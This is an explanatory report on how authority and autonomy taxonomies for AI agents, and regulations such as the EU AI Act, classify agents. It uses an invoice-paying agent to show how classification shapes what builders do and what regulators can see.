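# How authority taxonomies for AI agents shape what builders do and what regulators see

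## What classification systems do, and what an authority taxonomy for AI agents is

An authority taxonomy for AI agents sorts them into classes by how much they may do without a person's consent, and each class carries consequences. For example, a company might only have to log the actions of an agent in a low class, but have to pay for an outside test before using one in a high class. Researchers, companies and international bodies published several such schemes in 2025 and 2026, but classification systems with consequences are much older. Doctors code causes of death, insurers code treatments, and lenders score borrowers. Scholars who have studied the older systems report that people usually change their behavior when an official sorts them or their products, and that the resulting records can mislead the official who relies on them.

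An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal somebody has given it by taking actions with tools, such as sending messages, running code or paying bills. A tool is any software the AI model can operate. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent as compound software, with one or more models inside an environment where they can act. The OECD's definition, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, adds that an agent adapts to changing inputs and contexts, which separates it from ordinary automation. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, offers a practical test: a job may suit an agent if people can state what success looks like without specifying every step, whereas a job with every step scripted in advance is automation. According to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative"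 for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from the US standards agency NIST, agents can already work alone for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop.

In an invented but realistic case, a wholesale firm runs an invoice agent that reads suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to a purchase order, and pays any bill of up to €1,000 without asking. For larger bills, it prepares the payment and waits for a clerk to approve it. According to *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, by the market analyst Forrester, agents already take in invoices from emails and supplier portals, and some companies let AI handle parts of the bill-paying process from end to end.

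### Authority, autonomy and capability

Capability is what an agent is able to do. The invoice agent can read a scanned bill in Portuguese and detect that it duplicates one from last month. Autonomy is how far the agent works without human involvement. The invoice agent runs all weekend without anyone checking it until Monday. Authority is what the agent is permitted to do, and which actions need a person's consent first. The invoice agent may pay up to €1,000 on its own but must ask before paying more.

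A manager can raise the limit to €10,000 in an afternoon, which changes the agent's authority but not its capability. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil compare this to an employee who is able to do a task but still needs a signature first. They rate capability and permission on separate five-step scales. Managers choose a permission level no higher than the agent's capability level, based on how much harm the agent could do, whether anyone could undo its actions, and who would answer for them. Zheng and colleagues rated one of the company's data engineering agents high on capability but deliberately kept its permission level lower. Because the company is describing its own scheme, the paper shows little beyond the fact that the separation is workable.

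An agent's level of autonomy can also differ from its level of authority. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has a fair amount of autonomy and very little authority. A personal digital assistant that accesses its owner's accounts and acts on the owner's behalf needs far closer scrutiny. Feng, McDonald and Zhang similarly describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It might run all day unsupervised, while an agent with many powerful tools stops to consult its user.

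The vocabulary is not settled. Zheng and colleagues use "allowed autonomy" to mean mostly what this report calls authority. The World Economic Forum playbook defines authority broadly to include permission to read, write, communicate or transact and, where a company grants it explicitly, the power to make binding commitments. Measurement causes more serious confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, points out that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. An agent could therefore earn a high autonomy rating because it is good at its job, even if its owner makes it ask permission at every step. A regulator who read that rating as a measure of authority would overestimate what the agent is allowed to do.

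### The ideal classification and the working one

Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) is an influential account of how such schemes work in practice. It comes from science and technology studies (STS), the social and historical study of how people make and use science, technology and standards. Its cases include the coding of diseases, the treatment of tuberculosis patients and race classification under apartheid. Bowker and Star define a classification system as a set of boxes, real or metaphorical, into which people put things in order to do some kind of work with them.

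Bowker and Star write that an ideal classification system would sort by one consistent principle, as a family tree sorts by descent. Each thing would belong to only one class, and the classes together would cover everything in the system's domain. Bowker and Star had found no working system that met these requirements, and they doubted that any could.

Their reasons are mundane. People mix principles when they classify. A librarian may shelve books by subject but put the best sellers on a separate rental shelf and lock away the rare and pornographic ones. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's list for recording illness and death, mixes at least four principles. Classes fail to be mutually exclusive when people disagree about where a case belongs, as they do in medicine when a disease is controversial or carries a stigma. Classification systems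 are often incomplete because of money. A developer may prefer that nobody record a new species on a valuable building site, and an office that knows about an anomaly may find it too expensive to add to its records.

The invoice agent raises the same problems. Zheng and colleagues criticize autonomy scales borrowed from driving automation for combining capability and permission in a single progression, which mixes two principles of classification. Their own scale separates the two, but its levels are hard to keep mutually exclusive. At the third level, agents need approval for their actions unless somebody can reverse the action or limit the damage. At the fourth, people set goals and limits in advance and approve no individual step. For payments above €1,000, the invoice agent belongs at the third level. For payments below €1,000, it appears to belong at the fourth, but if the bank can recall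 a payment, it may belong at the third. Suppose the firm then adds a second agent that checks deliveries and can tell the first to hold a payment. A scheme written for single agents has no obvious category for the pair. The World Economic Forum playbook treats agents that work together as one system when a company authorizes them. This is a reasonable convention, but somebody still has to decide where the system ends.

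None of this makes a taxonomy useless. The ICD has all of these defects, and Bowker and Star nonetheless call it highly effective.

### How a classification drops out of sight

People notice a classification while they are arguing over it. Once the result goes into a form, a software menu or a codebook, the people who use it see only the categories. The first version of the ICD had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets then in use, and a doctor ticking one of them would have had no way of knowing that.

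Bowker and Star also describe an earlier study by Gerson and Star of how a health insurer classified treatments for reimbursement. Doctors wanted the finest categories possible so they could bill each procedure separately. Data-entry staff and hospital administrators wanted fewer, coarser categories because they were quicker to use. Outsiders received the forms and a copy of the codebook but saw none of this disagreement.

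This is what Bowker and Star mean when they treat classification as infrastructure. Like the wiring in a wall, it supports a lot of activity, people notice it mainly when it breaks, and it is slow and expensive to change because so much else depends on it. The invoice agent's €1,000 limit could become just as hard to change. Somebody in the finance department picked the figure, perhaps because it was a round number. Once it is in a configuration file and an official register of agents, the next finance manager is likely to treat it as a fact about the agent, and a regulator may base a rule on it.

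Their evidence comes from archives, interviews and fieldwork. It shows in detail how a choice gets hidden, but little about how often this happens or how much harm it does. It is therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for predicting what an investigation will find.

### Gaming, residual categories and invisible work

Gaming means changing a system, its description or its measurement to get a better class without reducing the risk the class stands for. Bowker and Star tell of an American academic whose health insurance covered several therapy sessions a year. Each year she and her psychoanalyst discussed what diagnosis to put on the claim form. It had to sound serious and long-term but do her no harm if it leaked. They settled on obsessive-compulsive because they thought no academic would ever suffer professionally for it. They chose the label for the insurer, and it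 didn't change her condition. This is one friend's anecdote, but Bowker and Star cite research on psychiatrists and patients that documents similar negotiations. They also describe how, in the nineteenth century, ships that had called at ports on the way back from Mecca had to sit in quarantine before they could get a clean bill of health. The delay was costly, and a black market soon appeared in clean bills, which did nothing to reduce the risk of cholera.

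A residual category holds whatever the defined classes do not cover. It may have a name, such as "other", or no name, as when a clerk puts an odd case in the nearest category or leaves it out. The ICD's designers used the phrase "not elsewhere classified" throughout the list but never as a top-level heading, so that uncertain cases would stay near the diseases they resemble instead of collecting in one place. Some cases can still fit oddly. For example, some cultures accept spirit possession as a cause of death but the ICD does not include it, so a statistician could end up filing such a death under "non-existent disease".

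Invisible work is labour that a system depends on but that its categories and records do not show. Cause-of-death statistics depend on a great deal of it. A manual from 1927 listed some 8,300 terms for causes of death that might occur together, which allowed 34 million combinations on a single certificate. Complete instructions would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. No doctor could work like that, and most found the task boring. Studies of death certificates show that doctors instead fall back on favourite categories, which vary by region, and that autopsy results often differ from the code on the form. The published table gives a number for each disease but does not show the physicians' work of choosing among them. Hospital billing is a clearer case, because it traditionally included nurses' care in the price of the room instead of listing it separately.

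### What depends on an agent's class

The wholesale firm has to care about its agent's class because other people will act on it. The class can determine the firm's duties. Larsen would have companies log and monitor every agent and add safeguards as authority and autonomy rise, and a law could similarly require a trained supervisor or an outside audit above a certain class. The firm may also have to record and report what the agent may do, who is responsible for it, and what went wrong. The class can also help others decide how far to trust the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Other developers and even other agents could read them. Agents certified at the top two levels might then face harder testing of their long-term planning, and a supplier could check the certificate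 before accepting an order from the firm's software.

So when such classes carry consequences, what do builders change, and what does a regulator then see?

Suppose the law requires an annual audit for any agent that may pay more than €1,000 on its own. That figure is a class boundary, a line at which duties, costs or trust change. Economists would also call it a notch, because a firm bears the whole cost of the audit as soon as its agent's limit exceeds €1,000 by a single euro. A firm whose agent could previously pay €5,000 might lower the limit to €1,000, which is presumably what the legislators wanted, since the agent can now do less damage. Another firm might game the rule by registering a limit of €1,000 per payment and letting its agent settle a €4,000 bill in four instalments. A third might rewrite its description of the agent so that a clerk nominally approves each day's payments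 with one click. If the law lets each firm decide which class its own system belongs to, which is called self-classification, nobody outside the firm may check that description when it is written.

Builders can also respond to a classification without trickery. Bowker and Star observe that things tend to become more like their labels. A director whose film falls in the X-rated class, for example, has a strong incentive to make it really X-rated. Similarly, a firm that has already paid for the audit might see little reason to keep its agent's limit near €1,000.

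Much of this looks alike to the regulator. The register would probably show bunching, an excess of agents with limits at or just under €1,000, but she could not tell from the figures alone which firms had made their agents safer and which had only changed the paperwork. Public health officials have long had a similar problem. Bowker and Star report that where death certificates are public, doctors sometimes spare the family by recording a death from syphilis as heart failure or a suicide as a stroke. Some countries responded by splitting the certificate in two, with a public one for the funeral director and an anonymous one for the statisticians.

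## The authority taxonomies proposed and used for AI agents

Several newer schemes take their scale of autonomy from the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. Each level is named after the user's role. To show what changes between levels, the paper keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same. At every level, the user asks the agent to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

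### Five levels, named after the user's role

At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help, as with a coding "copilot". The agent might suggest search terms or summarize a report, but it does nothing the user hasn't requested or approved. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent can both plan and carry out parts of the job, often at the same time, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent takes the lead and asks for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over the work or edit the agent's output.

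At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent turns to the user only when something has failed, it needs a password, or it has reached an action that requires approval. The user can specify those actions beforehand. At level 5, the user is an observer, who can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think one might be justified in a sealed-off test environment, or where human involvement demonstrably makes the results worse.

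Levels 3 and 4 can look similar to an observer. Before writing its final report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent might choose a casual document with bullet points and ask the user to confirm.

The invoice agent is at level 4 because the firm decided in advance that a clerk must approve any payment above €1,000. But a "user" in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request, and that can be another AI agent. If one of the firm's other agents sent the requests and gave the approvals, the invoice agent would still be at level 4, although no person would approve anything.

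### Autonomy certificates

The levels have no legal or commercial consequences of their own. Feng, McDonald and Zhang would attach some through autonomy certificates. Each certificate would set an agent's maximum level for one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a company.

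To get a certificate, a developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer runs its own private tests and either grants the certificate or asks for a revised agent or a better case. The certificate is attached to the agent's metadata. A new tool or working environment can invalidate it, in which case the developer has to apply again, though the issuer could handle minor changes faster.

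Feng, McDonald and Zhang also sketch a test, which they call an assisted evaluation, that sets an agent's level by how much help it needs from a user. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involved. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes.

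This fits awkwardly with their own definition. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, but the test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed. An invoice agent that paid a fifth of its bills wrongly would fail the first round, so the tester would rate it below level 5, even if its owner had left it running with no human involvement.

### Schemes that add the reach and risk of an agent's actions

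An agent that only reads documents and an agent that moves money can both be at level 4. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore add a second scale. They work at fortiss, a software research institute of the state of Bavaria, and they write for public offices and other regulated organizations. Their autonomy scale is an adaptation of the five user roles. Their agency scale describes what a system can perceive and affect:

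| Agency level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason and write using only the material it receives |
| 2 | Use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields |
| 3 | Read outside sources, such as a database of court cases, without changing them |
| 4 | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records |
| 5 | Make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions and payments |

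Safin and Balta say reversibility belongs on the agency scale because it depends on the action, not on who authorized it. For example, a clerk's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover.

Safin and Balta mainly argue that designers can't choose the two levels independently. The more autonomously an agent works, the fewer chances people have to correct its mistakes, so it should have less power to cause serious ones. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run with almost no supervision. An agent that files contracts or makes purchases without individual approvals faces the highest technical and legal barriers. Safin and Balta sketch this trade-off as a set of curves but assume no formal relationship.

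A system's position on the two scales helps a designer see what to change. The designer can add a checkpoint, which is a pause at a step fixed in advance, like the clerk's approval of large bills. The designer can also use escalation, where the agent decides when to stop, for example because an invoice looks odd. Other options are to restrict the agent's tools or to have it prepare pending payments that a person releases, which would move it from agency level 5 to level 4.

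*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts agents into three tiers, each with recommended controls. It is meant mainly for organizations that build their own agents. The organization scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, the number of systems it reaches, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. It also chooses one of the five user-role levels. A score of 3 on any dimension, or a user-role level of 5, puts the agent in Tier 3. Tier 1 controls include documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 can involve outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and board approval.

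Under the rules Liu and colleagues published, an agent's highest single score and its autonomy level decide its tier in practice. They also calculate an average score, which they say helps to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but the other rules already separate them. An agent qualifies for Tier 1 only if it scores 1 on everything, so its average is also 1. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2, which already puts the agent in Tier 2.

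This rule makes the bottom tier very hard to reach. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agents, and none falls in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer lands in Tier 2, because it retains information from the session and may have access to confidential code, although their table of coding tools lists Tier 1 as the expected result. They defend the strict rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

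Liu and colleagues' treatment of payments is harder to defend. Their scoring guide gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3. Yet they give their typical transaction agent, which they describe as handling purchases and payments, a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. As a result, it falls in Tier 2. They call their scores illustrative and acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently, but here they appear to have applied their own guide inconsistently.

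### Schemes based on relationships and liability

*Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) sorts robots and agents into three classes by how deeply they have entered human life, rated as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical presence, social relationships and thinking. Confined Actors, such as industrial robot arms and diagnostic software, would face stricter product liability and safety certification. The companies behind Socially-Aware Interactors, such as companion robots and AI tutors, would have duties of care, and the systems themselves would get some protection against arbitrary shutdown, because people may depend on them. CPST-Integrated Agents, which rate deep on all four dimensions and mostly don't exist yet, would get a limited form of legal personhood similar to a corporation's.

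The social rating matters most because moderate social integration makes a system a candidate for the middle class whatever its other ratings. Since relationships can develop after a sale, Ning and Ding want authorities to reassess systems after major updates or a period such as 12 months, or when users report a change. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the combined ratings and that systems with little human contact, such as trading algorithms, may need different definitions.

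Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) wrote *An Autonomy-Based Classification* to help courts and insurers decide who pays when an agent causes harm. They take their model from British law on self-driving cars. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. If it speeds, an authorized company is responsible, typically the manufacturer or software developer. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates an injured person promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

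Their five levels for agents reflect how general the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can use. As the user loses control, liability moves towards the developer, which here means everyone who builds the model or the software around it. An injured person would not have to work out which of those companies made the crucial mistake.

The policy brief is inconsistent about where liability begins to shift away from the user. In the summary, the user is largely liable at levels 1 and 2, responsibility starts to move at levels 3 and 4, and the developer bears more of it at level 5. In the main text, liability stays with the user through level 3 and moves away at levels 4 and 5. A company with a level 3 agent would care a great deal about which passage a court followed. *Levels of Autonomy*, by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, had offered the first version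 of the idea as a preliminary taxonomy to structure discussion.

### Official approaches in the EU, Singapore and the UK

The EU's AI Act sorts AI mainly by purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that creates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The next level, high-risk, includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. These uses carry much heavier duties than the two levels below. A system can be high-risk even if a person makes every final decision. AIhub, a site for AI research news and essays, reports that the EU's Digital Omnibus proposal has pushed meaningful enforcement of the Act to 2027–2028 and that the EU has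 withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

Singapore has a framework specifically for agents. The country's digital ministry announced it at Davos in January 2026, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), as guidance for organizations. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy. It reduces the five user roles to four degrees of human involvement:

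- The agent proposes and the human operates, reviewing every action.
- The agent and human collaborate, with approval at significant steps.
- The agent operates and the human approves only critical steps.
- The agent operates and the human observes.

One of IMDA's examples of a critical step is a payment above a set amount, which is exactly how the invoice agent works.

IMDA lists factors for a company to use in its own risk assessment, rather than attaching a fixed set of duties to any of these degrees. Some factors, such as access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, affect how bad a failure would be, while others, such as the complexity of the task, affect how likely a failure is.

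The framework describes how Dayos, which sells business automation software, went further and built its own classes for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go into Tier 1. The agent handles these without an engineer, although the employee who made the request confirms the result and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Another 30% go into Tier 2, where the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings. Dayos reports that it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in license fees, but IMDA gives no error rates.

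Dayos classifies actions, so a single agent works under all three tiers. Its criteria would also be difficult for the wholesale firm, because Tier 1 covers only actions that Dayos can fully reverse, and a €900 payment to a fraudster may not qualify.

British regulators have also described levels of autonomy, but they don't let a company's responsibility depend on them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. According to the law firm Ashurst, the DRCF's foresight paper, *The future of agentic AI*, has five levels: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor, with the last two largely theoretical. The paper warns that users may struggle to contest an agent's decision to deny a refund. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports the DRCF's position that no UK regulator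 will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, because an organization must comply with the law however autonomous its agent is.

The four regulators then turned to personal AI agents. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to these agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use them. On 16 November, the DRCF members wrote jointly to ministers about what they expect from companies that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). A week later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) added the financial regulator's own expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

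This is in tension with the liability levels that Soder and colleagues propose. Under their proposal, a more autonomous agent would move liability away from its user, whereas the British regulators leave the deploying company's duties unchanged. The two approaches can partly coexist, since compensating an injured person is separate from complying with consumer or data protection law. The comparison with cars is also weaker for businesses, because the wholesale firm chose the €1,000 limit itself and could lower it at any time, while a passenger does not decide how much a car may do alone.

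### One invoice agent under seven schemes

The table applies each scheme's published criteria to the invoice agent. The liability level is the least certain entry because the agent's narrow task suggests a low level, but the lack of oversight of its small payments suggests a higher one.

| Scheme | What it measures | Where the invoice agent falls | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | Level 4 of 5 (approver) | Nothing by itself; a certificate could name level 4 as the maximum |
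| Safin and Balta | Human involvement and the reach of actions | Agency 5 of 5; autonomy 4 for large bills and 5 for small ones | A reason to add checkpoints or reduce the agent's reach |
| Liu and colleagues | The highest of twelve risk scores, plus autonomy level | Tier 3 of 3 by the scoring guide; Tier 2 by their typical transaction agent | Controls such as outside validation in Tier 3, or a kill switch in Tier 2 |
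| Ning and Ding | Integration into human life | Confined Actor, the lowest of 3 | Product liability and safety certification |
| Soder and colleagues | The user's control | Probably level 3 or 4 of 5 | The user is liable, or liability starts moving to the developer |
| AI Act, as described by the European Commission | Mainly purpose | Probably minimal or no risk | No high-risk duties |
| IMDA | Human involvement, action-space and risk factors | Agent operates, human approves | The firm's own risk assessment and choice of controls |

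Software that pays small bills without a pause but involves a clerk in large payments is in the lowest class of one scheme and the highest class of another. Ning and Ding's criteria put it in the lowest class, with robot arms, because nobody forms a relationship with it. The ARC scoring guide puts it in the highest because it can complete payments and reach outside companies' systems. The two schemes with almost the same autonomy scale also classify small payments differently. Feng, McDonald and Zhang reserve level 5 for agents that offer the user no way to get involved, so the software is below level 5 because the clerk is involved in large payments. Safin and Balta allow the level to vary from step to step, so a €900 payment made without a pause is at level 5.

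Some changes to the agent would change its classification in one scheme but not in the others. If the firm also used the agent to decide which consumers could get a loan, it would become high-risk under the AI Act, but the user's role would not have to change. If the firm removed the clerk's approval, the agent would move to the last of IMDA's four degrees, where the human only observes, but its purpose under the AI Act would stay the same.

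Raising the payment limit from €1,000 to €10,000 would probably change none of the classes in the table. The clerk would still be an approver, the action would still be a payment, and the agent would already be in Tier 3 under the ARC guide. The larger possible loss should count in a risk assessment of the kind IMDA recommends, but the company makes that assessment internally, and it doesn't change the agent's degree of human involvement. So someone who saw only the agent's class could miss a tenfold increase in what it may spend without consent.

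### The case for sorting agents by authority

The most practical argument for classifying agents by authority is that it lets regulators set proportionate duties. A single set of duties for all agents would be too heavy for a scheduling assistant or too light for software that pays bills. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that firms asked the DRCF for rules based on outcomes and tied to different levels of autonomy. The law firm Wiggin similarly reports that businesses wanted duties to reflect what a system does as well as how autonomous it is, rather than a simple division into agentic and non-agentic tools. But duties will be proportionate only if the classes separate harmless agents from riskier ones, and ARC's bottom tier currently offers little relief to a company with a harmless agent.

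A shared vocabulary would also help. *Defining AI Agents* contrasts OpenAI's definition, which emphasizes completing tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which emphasizes a model directing its own process and use of tools. It also cites research in which users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. A buyer who knew that "level 4" meant named actions required approval could at least ask which actions those were.

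So far, the schemes have added to the confusion by using the same words for different things. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use "operator" for the human's role at the lowest level of autonomy, while the British spectrum uses it for a kind of agent in the middle of the scale. They use "collaborator" for the user of an ordinary level 2 product, while in the British spectrum it means a largely theoretical kind of agent. A company that followed their usage and told a British regulator it had a "collaborator" system could give entirely the wrong impression.

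Feng, McDonald and Zhang mainly argue that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately. A scale helps because developers can otherwise easily let an agent do more each time its model improves. Using one, the wholesale firm has to decide whether it wants a clerk to advise, approve or only watch, and it can keep a very capable agent at a low level. Soder and colleagues expect clear liability to strengthen this effect, because it would give developers a reason to build approval steps, audit trails and emergency controls.

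Feng, McDonald and Zhang also note that choosing a lower level does not always reduce risk much. Many companies' safety frameworks treat an AI system as more dangerous if it can complete a task such as earning money entirely on its own. A level 5 agent might meet that threshold, while a level 4 agent, which has to wait for approval, might not. The paper points out that the two agents pose similar risks if the user only has to click "approve".

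## How a system is given its class, and by whom

A system's class depends on both the system and the procedure used to classify it. Someone gathers evidence, applies rules to it and records an answer, and the procedure determines who may use judgment and when. Cause-of-death coding illustrates this well because its rules are old, detailed and public.

### From a death to a single code

Suppose a woman with diabetes and chronic hepatitis B develops cirrhosis, which raises the pressure in the veins of her esophagus until one bursts and she bleeds to death. On the World Health Organization's standard death certificate, the doctor writes the bleeding on the top line and works backwards, one cause per line, to the hepatitis. The diabetes goes in a separate part of the form, for conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of that sequence.

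A coder, usually with software, then gives each condition an ICD code and looks for the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain. If the condition on the lowest line could have caused everything above it, the coder normally selects that one. Other rules apply when the doctor has listed the causes in an implausible order or written something too vague on the lowest line. Here the underlying cause is hepatitis B, and the main statistics count the death once, under that heading.

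Information disappears at every step. The doctor leaves out whatever she doesn't know or prefers not to write. If she writes "probably" in front of a diagnosis, the coder ignores the word. Selecting one cause discards the order of events and the diabetes, so a researcher who counted diabetes deaths from the main table would miss this woman. Some statistical offices, including the American one, also publish files listing every condition on each certificate, so researchers can recover what the last step discarded, but not what the doctor left out.

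The coding rules leave coders little discretion, so two coders with the same certificate should reach the same code. This helps make figures comparable between countries, but neither coder has seen the patient. The doctor has already made almost all the judgments when filling in the form. A taxonomy for agents could have the same weakness if its rules for turning a description into a class were strict but the builder was free to decide what the description said.

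### Driving levels record what the manufacturer intended

Many autonomy scales for agents borrow from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, which defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so nobody has to respond.

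The manufacturer decides which level a feature has. Section 8.2 of the standard states that levels are "Assigned, Rather than Measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. SAE International's practical reason is that nobody can specify a set of tests that would conclusively verify a level. The standard includes a flow chart of questions for choosing a level, with a note that the answers cannot be derived empirically.

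Testing alone cannot establish whether a driving feature is Level 3 or Level 4, because the difference depends on whether its designers are relying on a person to deal with failures. A car might stop itself safely in a thousand simulated failures and still be Level 3, if its designers were relying on a person to deal with some other kind of failure.

Neither poor performance nor human supervision changes a driving system's level. A Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 even if it meets a road it can't handle. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still defined as the person ready to take over. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every journey.

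Classifying a car by what its designers intend suits the purpose of SAE International's standard, which is to tell people what role they have. A driver needs to know whether the designers expect her to take over, even if the car has rarely needed her so far. SAE International also writes that the standard imposes no requirements and that a level is not a judgment about safety. But when a legislator attaches duties to the levels, the company that would bear those duties is also the authority on the intentions that determine its car's level. Tesla's use of Level 2 has made this problem familiar.

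If the clerk stopped reading the large bills and approved them all, a scheme that worked like J3016 would leave the invoice agent's level unchanged, just as J3016 leaves a driving system's level unchanged when the driver falls asleep.

### Article 6 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also starts from the maker's intentions, but it gives the maker less control over how to describe them. Article 6 makes two groups of systems high-risk. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs an outside assessment. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An office agent that is high-risk would normally fall into the second group.

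Whether a use is on the list depends on the system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider intends. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, list where to look for that purpose: instructions, advertising, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the system will be classed as high-risk. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service does not change this if the company's examples or marketing promote them.

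According to the European Commission's draft, a customer also becomes a provider when it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If the wholesale firm bought a general office agent and used it to rank job applicants, the firm would take on the provider's duties.

A listed use is not the end of the matter. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. At least one of four conditions must apply, and the provider judges for itself whether one does. As PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems*, a law firm's guide, lists them, the provider must intend the system to do one of the following:

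- Perform a narrow procedural task.
- Improve the result of something a person has already done.
- Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- Prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

A listed system cannot use any of these exceptions if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or finances. For example, an agent that only copies names and dates from job applications into a spreadsheet could qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. One that scores the applicants would almost certainly be profiling them, so its provider could not use an exception even if a manager read every application afterwards.

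The draft guidelines also rule out some easy ways of changing a system's class by redesigning it. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a guide from the legal blog Data Protection Report, quotes a passage saying that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The kind of involvement may still help to show that the system only does preparatory work. The autonomy scales work differently. Adding an approval step moves an agent from level 5 to level 4 in the scheme by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, but it would not by itself change a recruitment agent's class under the Act.

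Splitting a system into parts would not keep it out of the high-risk class. The law firm Freshfields reports that an assessor must treat divided systems as a whole, including groups of agents that coordinate their actions. A component can stay outside the class only if it is genuinely separable, does procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

A provider that uses an exception must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and show the document to a national authority on request. Under Article 49, it must also register itself and the system in an EU database. If an authority later disagrees, it can require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them.

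The provider's discretion depends on what counts as a significant risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Commission has not provided a method for calculating it. If providers can choose their own method, they may choose one that puts their systems in a lower class, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". This is a prediction based on the law's incentives, and nobody can yet test it on high-risk systems because the main duties have not started.

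### What changed in 2026

The duties were due to begin in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the four exceptions or the rule on profiling.

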